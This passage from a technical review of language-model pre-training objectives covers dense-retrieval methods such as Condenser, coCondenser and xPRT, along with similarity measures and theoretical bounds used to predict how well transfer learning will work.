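MLM alone accounts for about three quarters of the auto-encoding gain in the first column and nearly all of it in the second, so most of the benefit comes from a loss that does not train the classification vector. This may also explain why Condenser kept its lead on MS MARCO and the inverse cloze model did not, since Lee and colleagues gave their model no additional MLM training. However, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned only on full training sets, so their results do not show how much the short circuit contributes with 500 or 1,000 examples, where Condenser's advantage was clearest.

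Bag-of-words prediction trains the classification vector more directly. The model multiplies this vector by BERT's word embeddings to predict which tokens occur in the text, regardless of their order and without a decoder. For one passage that mentions a jail, its inmates and an ATM, the highest-scoring words from BERT's vector were "people", "them" and "person", none of which appear in the passage. After bag-of-words training, they were "account", "atm" and "jail".

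On the 18 BEIR datasets, the average score was 37.9 for BERT, 42.4 after more MLM and 44.3 with bag-of-words prediction added. Training the vector therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 6.4-point gain, beyond what ordinary pre-training adds. Ma and colleagues attribute this to vectors that retain more of the words in the text. Their explanation concerns what the vectors contain, so we can conclude little from it about attention.

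### Adding pairs of passages

Condenser's vectors hold information, but nothing in its pre-training makes similar texts produce similar vectors. To address this, *Unsupervised Corpus Aware Language Model Pre-training for Dense Passage Retrieval* (Gao and Callan, 2021) introduced coCondenser, which adds a contrastive loss that treats two random spans from one document as a matching pair. The MS MARCO score rose from 33.8 to 35.7, and from 36.6 to 38.2 when fine-tuning also included hard negatives (wrong passages that an earlier model had ranked highly).

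The contrastive loss may account for only part of coCondenser's gain. Condenser trained only on Wikipedia and books, while coCondenser's second stage trains on the collection that the model will later search. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the same change of training text raised plain MLM's score from 37.3 to 39.2, a gain as large as coCondenser's. On Natural Questions the text changed much less, since the questions are about Wikipedia, but coCondenser still raised the score from 83.2 to 84.3.

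Papers on later methods report further gains. *RetroMAE* (2022), an auto-encoding method that hides most of the text from its decoder, scored 39.3 on MS MARCO against coCondenser's 38.2. Déjean, Clinchant and colleagues (2023) warn in *Benchmarking Middle Trained Language Models for Neural Search* that such models were fine-tuned with different recipes, so published scores are a poor measure of what the pre-training adds.

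Pre-training that imitates one search task more closely can also be too specific to transfer well to others. *Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval* (2021) used 65 million machine-generated question–answer pairs from Wikipedia. In Gao and Callan's comparison, a BERT model pre-trained this way scored 83.7 on Natural Questions, close to coCondenser's 84.3, but 31.4 on MS MARCO's web queries, where coCondenser scored 38.2.

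In *xPRT*, Khanna, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison of these objectives so far. They started from E5, an encoder already trained on hundreds of millions of text pairs, and continued its training with each objective on the same web pages. They then tested every model on 41 MTEB tasks without fine-tuning. None of five existing objectives raised E5's average of 53.1 by more than 0.4 points, and RetroMAE lowered it slightly at all three data sizes. However, the set-up favoured small changes because it used a very low learning rate and penalised moving away from E5.

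The paper's own method, xPRT, added 1.8 to 1.9 points under the same conditions. It picks a representative passage from a page and the passages most related to it. It then trains the model so that the first passage's vector can be used to identify its closest partner and to help predict hidden words in the others.

The choice of partner passage matters most. Starting from BERT, xPRT scored 29.2 on retrieval, compared with 19.7 for RetroMAE. When Khanna and colleagues replaced the related passage with a random one from the same page, xPRT's score fell to 19.9. Two random passages from a web page often have little to do with each other, because pages contain menus and link lists as well as prose. Ranking partners only by the distinctive words the passages shared gave 29.9, so the result does not depend on using E5 to rank them.

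Khanna and colleagues did not fine-tune any of these models, so it remains unknown whether related passages also reduce the number of labelled examples a bi-encoder needs.

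## Measures of similarity as predictors of transfer

Most of the studies so far ran the transfer experiment first and then used similarity to explain the scores. Predicting transfer requires measuring similarity before fine-tuning. The measure also has to help with a particular decision, such as which pre-trained model to start from or which extra text to train it on, and a measure that works for one decision can fail for another.

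### Comparing texts

The simplest measures compare word frequencies. If $P(w)$ is the share of word $w$ in the task's text and $Q(w)$ its share in the pre-training text, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} .$$

Suppose the pre-training text contains only "the", "bank" and "river", in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the task's text has shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the task's text from the pre-training text is the sum of 0, −0.11 and 0.28, which is 0.17. Texts with identical shares have a divergence of 0. The measure is not symmetric, since swapping the two texts gives 0.19. It is also infinite if the task's text contains a word that the pre-training text lacks. The 2019 comparison of ELMo and BERT uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids both problems by comparing each text with the average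 of the two.

Embedding similarity can match texts that use different words. A model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Perplexity can be measured without access to the pre-training text, because it depends only on how well the model predicts the task's text. But perplexity can be high either because a text is unlike the pre-training text or because it is inherently unpredictable. A list of random telephone numbers, for example, would have high perplexity even for a model trained on many such lists.

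### One task in many languages, many tasks in one

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested whether models do better on tasks whose text resembles their pre-training text. They used Pythia-6.9B, a decoder trained on the Pile, a mostly English collection, and T5 v1.1 XL, an encoder-decoder trained on C4. They also used Flan-T5 XL, a version of T5 further trained on more than 1,800 tasks with written instructions.

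Yauney and colleagues first held the task fixed. Without fine-tuning, Pythia classified 1,000 posts by whether they came from a forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science. The researchers translated the posts into several languages and measured each version's KL divergence from the Pile. English was by far the closest and gave the highest accuracy. When they translated only part of each post, accuracy tended to fall steadily as the translated share grew. A multilingual inference test gave similar results. However, the divergence mainly separated English from the other languages, and did not predict which of the more distant languages would give higher accuracy.

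The next comparison was between tasks, using multiple-choice tests from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection that goes well beyond ordinary language exercises. The table shows the rank correlation between each similarity measure and accuracy when the prompt contains no worked examples. MAUVE, one of the measures, compares the whole distribution of text vectors in one dataset with that in another.

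| Measure | Sign if similarity helps | Pythia-6.9B | T5 v1.1 XL | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of word pairs | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Cosine with the closest pre-training document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Cosine with the closest 1,000 documents | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
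| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant after a correction for the team's 30 tests. With only about 16 tasks, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.7 to remain significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, most of the values are close to zero, and several have the wrong sign.

Flan-T5, the best of the three models, was the exception, and its accuracy fell as KL divergence rose. Plain T5 shows no such pattern, although its divergences are the same because both models were pre-trained on C4. Perhaps similarity predicts accuracy only once a model can do the tasks at all. It is equally possible that instruction training helped more on tasks with ordinary wording.

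Tasks also differ in difficulty, so Yauney and colleagues compared examples within each task. For each example, they searched all the pre-training data (365 million documents for C4) for the most similar document. The questions that Pythia answered correctly were no more similar to the Pile than those it got wrong. A 3-billion-parameter T5 fine-tuned on GLUE tasks gave the same result, whether they measured similarity to C4 or to the GLUE training examples.

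The measures did not agree with each other either. MAUVE and closest-document similarity should both rise as a task gets closer to the pre-training text, but across tasks they correlated at −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Neither correlation is significant, but there is no sign that the two measures capture the same thing. Whether a task counts as similar can therefore depend on which measure is used.

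The forum posts are the clearest evidence against text similarity as a predictor. Yauney and colleagues kept the same posts and translations but asked the model whether each post was made before or after noon. The text was as close to the Pile as before, but accuracy dropped to chance. Measures based on word frequencies and text embeddings depend only on the inputs, so they cannot distinguish an easy question about a text from an almost impossible one.

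Yauney and colleagues conclude that similarity is unlikely to be the single most important factor in this setting, but they do not claim to have disproved the similarity hypothesis. They note that the BIG-bench and GLUE tasks may all be so close to the pre-training text that the remaining differences don't matter, and that similarity might matter more in models with more than 7 billion weights. Their measures also do not cover every sense of similarity, and most of the experiments involved no fine-tuning.

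### Which text to add

Text similarity is more useful for deciding what a model should train on next. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued RoBERTa's masked language modelling for one pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens of text from one of four domains, then fine-tuned it on two classification tasks from that domain. As a control, they fine-tuned a version adapted to an unrelated domain on the same tasks. They also trained another version for 100 passes on only the task's own training texts, without the labels.

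The scores below are F1, averaged over five runs.

| Task (domain) | Labelled examples | No extra text | Task's domain | Unrelated domain | Task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (biomedical) | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| RCT (biomedical) | 18,040 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| ACL-ARC (computer science) | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| SciERC (computer science) | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
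| HyperPartisan (news) | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| AG News (news) | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Helpfulness (reviews) | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| IMDB (reviews) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Additional pre-training on text from the task's domain worked better than additional pre-training on unrelated text on all eight tasks. On five tasks, unrelated text made the model worse than no additional pre-training. The benefit therefore comes from the similarity between the text and the task, not just from more training. The task's own text worked better than text from the whole domain on five tasks, although there was far less of it.

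To predict which domains would gain most from further pre-training, Gururangan and colleagues compared each domain's 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words, with those in text like RoBERTa's pre-training data. News and reviews overlapped with that text more than biomedical and computer-science papers did, so the researchers expected the two scientific domains to benefit more. The four small datasets fit this prediction, with gains of 12.4 and 3.5 points in computer science, 2.3 in biomedicine and 1.6 in news. The four large datasets gained between 0 and 1.4 points regardless of domain, so the number of labelled examples mattered at least as much as distance from the pre-training data. The largest gain is on a test of only 139 examples, where RoBERTa's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across runs.

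RoBERTa's masked-word loss was 1.08 on news, 1.32 on biomedical papers, 1.63 on computer science and 2.10 on reviews. By this measure reviews are the most distant domain, whereas by vocabulary overlap they are one of the closest. Extra pre-training on reviews helped little, so vocabulary overlap was the better predictor here, though four domains are too few to establish that in general. Yauney and colleagues later found no correlation between vocabulary overlap and the fine-tuned scores on these data. Both findings can hold, because overlap might predict how much extra text will help without predicting how high the final score will be.

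### Which labelled task to train on first

Fine-tuning a model on a large labelled dataset before a small target dataset can greatly improve or harm its performance on the target task. *What to Pre-Train on?* (Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021) tested 42 of these intermediate tasks with each of 11 target tasks, limiting the targets to 1,000 training examples. The experiments used adapters, which are small new layers trained inside an otherwise frozen model. With RoBERTa, 53% of the combinations raised the target score and 44% lowered it. Accuracy on RTE, a small inference task, rose from 65.6 to 84.4 after training on another inference dataset. Training first on SNLI, also an inference dataset, reduced the F1 for named-entity recognition in news from 85.7 to 32.3.

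In *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the team looked for ways to pick a good intermediate task without trying them all. They fully fine-tuned BERT on pairs drawn from 33 tasks, and compared tasks in two ways. A text embedding is the average of BERT's hidden states over a dataset's inputs. A task embedding also depends on the labels. To compute it, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the task and then measured how strongly each weight $\theta_k$ affects the probability of the right label:

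$$F_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{2}.$$

A large $F_k$ means that a small change to the weight would change the model's answers considerably. Two tasks have similar embeddings if they depend on the same weights. Comparing tasks this way takes one fine-tuning run on the target task instead of one for each candidate.

Each method ranks 32 candidates, and the table shows the average position of the candidate that helped most. A random order would give an average of 16.5. The target tasks had 1,000 examples each.

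| Target task | By dataset size | Text embedding | Task embedding | Both embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Labelling words | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

For question answering and word labelling, testing the few source datasets that the embeddings rank highest will often find the best one. For classification, the embeddings barely improve on choosing the largest dataset. Vu and colleagues suggest that the classification datasets come from more varied sources, which makes shared text a weaker predictor of transfer. When they cut the source datasets to 1,000 examples as well, the STS Benchmark was the best source for six of the 11 classification tasks, including four inference tasks. Neither embedding predicted this, or that word-labelling tasks would help most on DROP, a reading test that requires counting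 and similar operations.

Poth and colleagues compared more selection methods and found that task embeddings did not carry over to another model. They measured regret, the percentage by which the score from the chosen intermediate task falls short of the score from the best one available. If the best task leads to a score of 80 and the chosen one to 76, the regret is 5%.

| Method of choosing | RoBERTa, first choice | RoBERTa, best of three | BERT, first choice | BERT, best of three |
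|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.1 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 7.5 |
| Largest dataset | 15.6 | 12.9 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Sentence embeddings of the text | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Task embeddings | 18.2 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Training on the target for one pass | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Task embeddings worked well for BERT, but for RoBERTa the task they ranked first was worse than a random choice. Sentence embeddings worked for both models and took less than a hundredth of the computation of short training runs. The comparison slightly favors sentence embeddings, because the embedding model had been trained on inference data and the STS Benchmark, which are among the tasks. With RoBERTa, sentence embeddings also did poorly on question answering, where their first choice had a regret of 17%.

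Matching the task's type also helped. Poth and colleagues grouped tasks by the kind of output head, such as one label per text or a marked span. Intermediate tasks of a different type from the target lowered the average score on eight of the 11 targets. Putting same-type tasks at the top of the ranking improved it in 77 of 99 combinations of target and method. The target and its difficulty stay fixed when choosing among labelled source tasks, so text similarity works for that choice even though it fails to predict which tasks are easy.

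### Which model to start from

Choosing a pre-trained model is a harder test for text similarity, since many models learned from much the same text. Transferability scores instead compare a model's outputs with the target labels. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed a score for models that already classify something. The method runs the target examples through the old classifier, counts how its labels $z$ go together with the new labels $y$, and uses those counts to predict the new labels. With $\theta(x_i)_z$ for the probability that the old model gives to $z$ on example $x_i$,

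$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{z} \hat{P}(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z .$$

Suppose the old model has two labels, A and B, and the new task has two favourable and two unfavourable reviews. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 on each favourable review and 0.2 on each unfavourable one. Averaging these probabilities gives a 0.82 chance that a review labelled A is favourable and a 0.89 chance that one labelled B is unfavourable. The correct label for each review then has a probability of 0.75, and LEEP is −0.29. An old model that gave both labels a probability of 0.5 on every review would score −0.69.

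Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP on 200 tasks made from a set of photographs in 100 classes, and it correlated with fine-tuned accuracy at 0.94 or higher. But the tasks had between two and 100 classes, and both accuracy and LEEP tend to fall as classes are added, which could inflate the correlation. On tasks with five classes and 50 examples per class, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.76 for the two source models. When Nguyen and colleagues used LEEP to choose among nine source models, it predicted accuracy well if they trained only a new head, and poorly if they fine-tuned the whole model.

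You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, argue that LEEP cannot score language models, whose pre-training has no labels of this kind. Their own score needs only the frozen features $F$ that a model produces for the target examples. It asks how probable the labels $y$ are under a linear layer with weights $w$, averaged over all the values that $w$ could take:

$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(w)\, p(y \mid F, w)\, dw .$$

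Averaging the likelihood over the weights $w$ protects against overfitting, where a model scores well because of one lucky set of weights. LogME is the logarithm of this average per example, with the assumed noise and the spread of $w$ set to the values that maximise it. You et al. used LogME to rank up to eight popular language models on each of seven GLUE tasks. On three tasks, the ranking exactly matched the order of the published fine-tuned scores. On MNLI, scoring one model took 1,157 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing features, while fine-tuning with a search for good settings took 100,200 seconds.

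LogME was less reliable in a wider test on language encoders. *Evidence > Intuition* (2022) reports mostly positive correlations between LogME scores and performance, but a noticeable drop in accuracy once the encoders were fully fine-tuned. It recommends keeping a longer list of candidates when a task is far from the encoder's pre-training. In *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model without Brute Force*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also doubt that conclusions about such scores from work on images hold for language.

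Both scores are weak after fine-tuning because they estimate how well a new head would do on frozen features. LEEP provably cannot exceed the log-likelihood of the best such head. Suppose one model reaches 80 with frozen features and another reaches 75, and fine-tuning adds 2 points to the first and 9 to the second. The second model ends up ahead, 84 to 82, although any good estimate of frozen performance would favour the first. The scores are therefore reliable for choosing a fine-tuned model only when the candidates gain similar amounts from tuning, and they do not predict those gains.

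### Which examples to fine-tune on

Similarity can also be measured between the fine-tuning data and the test. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models with about 7 billion weights on ten English datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. They measured the change in performance on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their BERT vectors. Across pairs of training dataset and benchmark, the correlation between BERTScore and average improvement was only 0.112, which was not significant and would account for about 1% of the variation.

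The subject of the data still mattered in some cases. Mathematics data helped most on mathematics tests, and coding data helped on coding tests. A general measure of text similarity evidently misses much of this effect.

Perplexity was a better predictor. Harada and colleagues found that, for many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model led to larger improvements. Perplexity is closer to the 2019 idea because it compares the fine-tuning data with what the model learned in pre-training. The result is the opposite of the domain experiments, where unfamiliar domains gained the most, but the amount of data differs. Billions of tokens can teach a model a new domain, while 1,000 examples probably cannot, and may work best when they only have to show a model how to use what it already knows.

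The evidence for perplexity as a predictor of transfer comes from ten datasets that also differ in other ways. ChatGPT generated UltraChat, one of the most helpful, while the three FLAN datasets, which lowered scores on most benchmarks, consist of older question-answering and reasoning tests. Text written by one language model is likely to have low perplexity for another, so low perplexity may partly reflect a conversational style that raises scores on some of the benchmarks.

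### Distance after fine-tuning

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, found a much stronger relationship between distance and benefit in medical images. They studied two models pre-trained on prostate scans, one by reconstructing hidden parts of the image and the other by a contrastive objective. They adapted both to five tasks and measured how far each model's features moved from their pre-trained state. The correlation between this distance and the gain over a specialised model was below −0.8, so the tasks that changed the features least tended to gain the most.

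The tasks ranked differently for the two models. Correcting distorted images moved the reconstruction model's features by 0.006 and the contrastive model's by 0.78, while marking lesions moved them by 0.54 and 0.005, respectively. Task difficulty cannot explain this reversal, because both models were given the same tasks. The result fits the idea that each pre-training objective suits different tasks.

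These results are open to some doubt because the paper tests only five tasks per model and reports identical gains for both models on classification and lesion marking. It also describes the reconstruction model's encoder as frozen during fine-tuning, in which case its features should not have changed.

Even if the correlation is sound, the distance can only be measured after fine-tuning, when the score is also known. Poth and colleagues had already tried a faster version on text. They trained each intermediate model on the target for 50 steps and ranked the models by how little their task embeddings changed. The top-ranked model had a regret of 3.3% for RoBERTa and 4.0% for BERT, far better than chance and close to the results of sentence embeddings, which need no training on the target.

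## Formal explanations of why a match helps

Theorists have mostly started from the label, which measures of text similarity leave out, and asked how it must relate to the missing words for a good word predictor to be useful. Their central argument has four premises:

1. Pre-training teaches the model how probable each word is in a given context.
2. The label is close to a linear function of those probabilities, so a weighted sum and a threshold give the right answer for nearly every text.
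3. The hidden states carry the probabilities in a form that a linear head can use.
4. The probabilities are about as accurate on the task's text as on the pre-training text.

If all four conditions hold, a small head on frozen features solves the task with few labelled examples, because it only has to learn the weights and the threshold.

Take four film reviews, each followed by "It was ___."

| Review | Label | "great" | "terrible" | Difference |
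|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delight from start to finish | favourable | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| I laughed all the way through | favourable | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A good cast wasted on a weak script | unfavourable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The plot drags and the jokes fall flat | unfavourable | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

Choosing the more probable word gets the third review wrong, perhaps because people write "great" more readily than "terrible". A threshold of 0.03 on the difference gets all four right, and a few labelled reviews are enough to find it.

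The head does not even need the probabilities. A language model computes them with a softmax, so if $h$ is the hidden state at the blank and $e_w$ the output vector of word $w$,

$$\log \frac{p(\text{great})}{p(\text{terrible})} = h \cdot (e_{\text{great}} - e_{\text{terrible}}).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $h$. The ratios for the four reviews are 6, 6, 1.3 and 0.3, so a threshold of 3 also sorts them correctly. This shortcut is no longer exact with weighted sums over many words.

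### A bound for next-word prediction

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, turned the argument into a theorem for causal models with frozen weights. Let $p^*_s$ be the vector of true next-word probabilities after text $s$. They call a task $(\tau, B)$-natural if some weights $v$, none larger than $B$ in size, solve it with a loss of at most $\tau$:

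$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le B} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(v^{\top} p^*_s,\, y)\right] \le \tau .$$

Here $y$ is 1 or −1, and $\ell$ is a loss such as the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\,v^{\top}p^*_s)$. Suppose the model's pre-training loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and every text is at least $\gamma$ times as probable in pre-training as in the task. Then a linear head on the model's own probabilities has a loss of at most

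$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}} .$$

The proof applies the ideal weights to the model's probabilities. The score changes by at most $B$ times the total error in the probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that error in terms of the excess pre-training loss. The factor $\gamma$ allows for the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on the task's texts. If those texts make up a thousandth of the pre-training text, the error on them could be $1{,}000\,\epsilon$.

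The bound gets the directions right but is far too loose to predict a score. In the film example, the hinge loss reaches zero only with weights of at least 50 on the two words, because the closest reviews differ by 0.04. With $B = 50$, $\tau = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and an excess loss of 0.1, the bound is 22, whereas a head that outputs zero for every review has a loss of 1. The bound would fall below 1 only with an excess loss under 0.0002. If the two words were ten times as probable, $B$ would fall to 5. Prompts such as "This movie is" make the informative words more likely, and Saunshi and colleagues give the resulting reduction in $B$ as one reason these prompts work.

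Yauney and colleagues cite this work as theoretical support for the idea that similar text lowers error. But in the theorem, text similarity affects only $\gamma$, while the label affects $\tau$ and $B$. Changing the task to predicting whether a forum post was written before noon leaves $\gamma$ unchanged but makes $\tau$ large, so the theorem is consistent with the chance-level accuracy they found.

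### Testing the premises on GPT-2

Saunshi and colleagues also tested how well the premises hold in a small GPT-2 model. They trained linear heads on different parts of its output, with and without a prompt after each text. They measured accuracy on SST film reviews and on AG News, which has four topics.

| Input to the head | Reviews | Reviews, prompt | News | News, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
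| Hidden state | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 chosen words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Random projection of all probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| None (whole model fine-tuned) | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

Thirty words out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 come within 4 to 7 points of the full hidden state, which supports the second premise well for sentiment and topic. One would also most expect the premise to hold on these tasks. A reader can complete "This article is about" with a topic, but no short continuation obviously captures whether two sentences mean the same thing.

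The third premise is weaker. The theorem for models with a softmax head applies to an average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, rather than to the hidden state. The two are linearly related only under an extra assumption about the softmax's normalising term. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the averaged vectors unexplained, depending on the dataset. The hidden state also scored higher than the averaged vectors on every task, and Saunshi and colleagues say their analysis does not explain why.

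### Hidden words that depend on the label

A different theorem puts the condition on the data instead of the model's probabilities. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, split each input into a visible part $X_1$ and a hidden part $X_2$, which the model learns to predict. They assume the two parts are independent once the label $Y$ is known.

Suppose "great" fills the blank in 10% of favourable reviews and 2% of unfavourable ones, and that nothing else in the review affects it. If the visible text makes a favourable label 75% likely, the best prediction for "great" is $0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.08$. Run backwards, a prediction of 0.08 gives a 75% chance of a favourable review. The model has had to work out the label's probability without ever having a label. In general,

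$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] = \sum_y P(Y = y \mid X_1)\; \mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y = y],$$

and a linear head can recover the label probabilities as long as the averages $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y=y]$ are linearly independent.

Exact independence is rare in text. After a favourable review of a comedy, "hilarious" is likelier than after a favourable review of a war film. Lee and colleagues therefore allow further hidden variables, such as genre, and a degree of leftover dependence. Their bound on the error of a linear head, beyond that of the best possible predictor, is, up to logarithmic factors,

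$$\sigma^2\frac{d_2}{n_2} + \frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{CI}}^2 + \epsilon_{\mathrm{pre}}^2}{\beta^2},$$

where $n_2$ is the number of labelled examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels and $d_2$ the size of the prediction target. The leftover dependence is $\epsilon_{\mathrm{CI}}$, the error in learning the pre-training task is $\epsilon_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and $\beta$ grows with the strength of the link between the hidden part and the label. More labelled data shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the others may require fine-tuning.

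Their example from language is a topic model, which draws every word of a document independently from a mixture of $k$ topics. The two halves of a document are then independent given the mixture, and the number of labelled examples needed grows only with $k$. This is a fair model for sorting news by topic, but it ignores word order, so it has little bearing on inference or paraphrase, where the 2019 comparison found the differences that need explaining.

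### Why dissimilar objectives can transfer

This theorem requires only that the hidden part vary with the label, so the pre-training task need not resemble the downstream one. The first letter of a hidden word meets this requirement because "g" is more likely after a good review and "t" after a bad one. This may explain why models pre-trained on such odd targets still learned something useful. A randomly assigned target has the same average under every label, so the guarantee does not apply.

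The independence condition also limits how much a model can learn from predicting a coarse target. A target with five possible values can separate at most five combinations of label and hidden variable. Consistent with this limit, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that scores mostly rose with the number of classes to predict. However, their models were fine-tuned and predicted many positions per text, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

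Another reason comes from work on multi-task learning. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) proves guarantees that depend on how diverse the source tasks are, not on how close any one of them is to the target. Predicting a word from a vocabulary of 30,000 resembles solving thousands of small classification tasks with one shared representation. On this view, the representation transfers well to a new task if some mixture of those small tasks covers it.

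### Hidden states behind the words

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, derived the linear relation by modeling text as the output of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes from word to word and each state produces words with its own probabilities. Each column of a matrix $W$ holds one state's word probabilities. The downstream label is a thresholded linear function of the starting state's probabilities given the text.

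An ideal masked language model outputs the vector $G = W q$ at a blank placed before the text, where $q$ holds the probabilities of the states at that position. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, then $q = W^{\dagger}G$, where $W^{\dagger}$ is a left inverse of $W$. A linear head can therefore recover $q$ and, from it, the label.

The independence condition can fail easily. Suppose a "praise" state produces "great" with probability 0.10 and "terrible" with 0.02, a "criticism" state has these probabilities reversed, and an "irony" state lies halfway between them on every word. A text that is certainly ironic gives the same word probabilities as one that is equally likely to be praise or criticism, so no head that takes only those probabilities as input can detect irony. The condition always fails when there are more states than words in the vocabulary, which Wei and colleagues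 acknowledge is probably the case for real text.

Soft prompt tuning, which keeps the model frozen and trains a few extra input vectors placed before the text, relaxes this condition. In the analysis, a soft prompt can rule out states that do not matter for the task. Ruling out irony, for example, makes praise and criticism separable again. Only the columns for the relevant states then have to be independent, though a technical condition on which states can follow which must also hold.

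Another version adds a memory that stays fixed through the text and holds facts such as the subject, place and sentiment, while the hidden state handles grammar. A head with attention can then use the positions that carry the most information. In a sentence about a cow in a pasture, these would include "pasture", which reveals the place, but not "the", which reveals almost nothing.

To check the theory, Wei and colleagues trained a small BERT-like model on artificial text with 10 symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states. Tuning both a soft prompt and a head worked better than tuning the head alone for every number of hidden states, most clearly when there were more states than symbols. With the memory added, the attention head reached nearly 100% accuracy. These results show that a trained network can come close to the ideal one in the proofs, but not that English resembles the artificial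 text.

### Bounds for a representation that moves

The results so far all keep the pre-trained weights fixed. *Risk Bounds for Transferring Representations With and Without Fine-Tuning* (McNamara and Balcan, 2017) covers both fixed and fine-tuned weights, for neural networks in general.

The obstacle they faced is visible in a simpler textbook bound. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, considers a classifier $h$ trained on a source task and applied unchanged to a target task:

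$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \mathbb{E}_S\left|f_S(X) - f_T(X)\right| + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_S, P_T).$$

$R_S$ and $R_T$ are the error rates on the two tasks, $f_S$ and $f_T$ give the correct labels, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two text distributions assign to any event. The middle term makes sense only if both tasks have the same set of labels, which word prediction and sentiment classification do not.

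McNamara and Balcan reuse the representation instead of the whole classifier. For a fixed representation, they bound the error on the target task, provided the two tasks are related in certain ways. Their argument uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. Because they assume this relation, an engineer can learn from the bound how a match would help, but not whether two tasks match. Users rarely even know the task on which a large modern model trained, so *Understanding the Transferability of Representations* (2023) bases its bound on a separate reference task.

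For fine-tuning, McNamara and Balcan use the source representation to build a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before the target data arrives, and derive a PAC-Bayes bound. The usual form of such a bound, for $n$ labelled examples and a failure probability $\delta$, is

$$R_T(Q) \le \hat{R}_T(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with $P$ the prior, $Q$ the distribution over weights after fine-tuning and $\hat{R}_T$ the training error. If both are normal distributions with the same spread, the KL term is proportional to the squared distance between the pre-trained and the fine-tuned weights. A match then has a precise meaning, which is that weights near the starting point already fit the task.

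If the KL term is 5,000, then with 5,000 labelled examples, roughly the size of the small sentence-pair tasks in the 2019 comparison, the square root is 0.71 and the bound is nearly useless. With MNLI's 392,000 examples, the square root is 0.08. For the same movement of the weights, this kind of bound gives a much weaker guarantee on a small dataset.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

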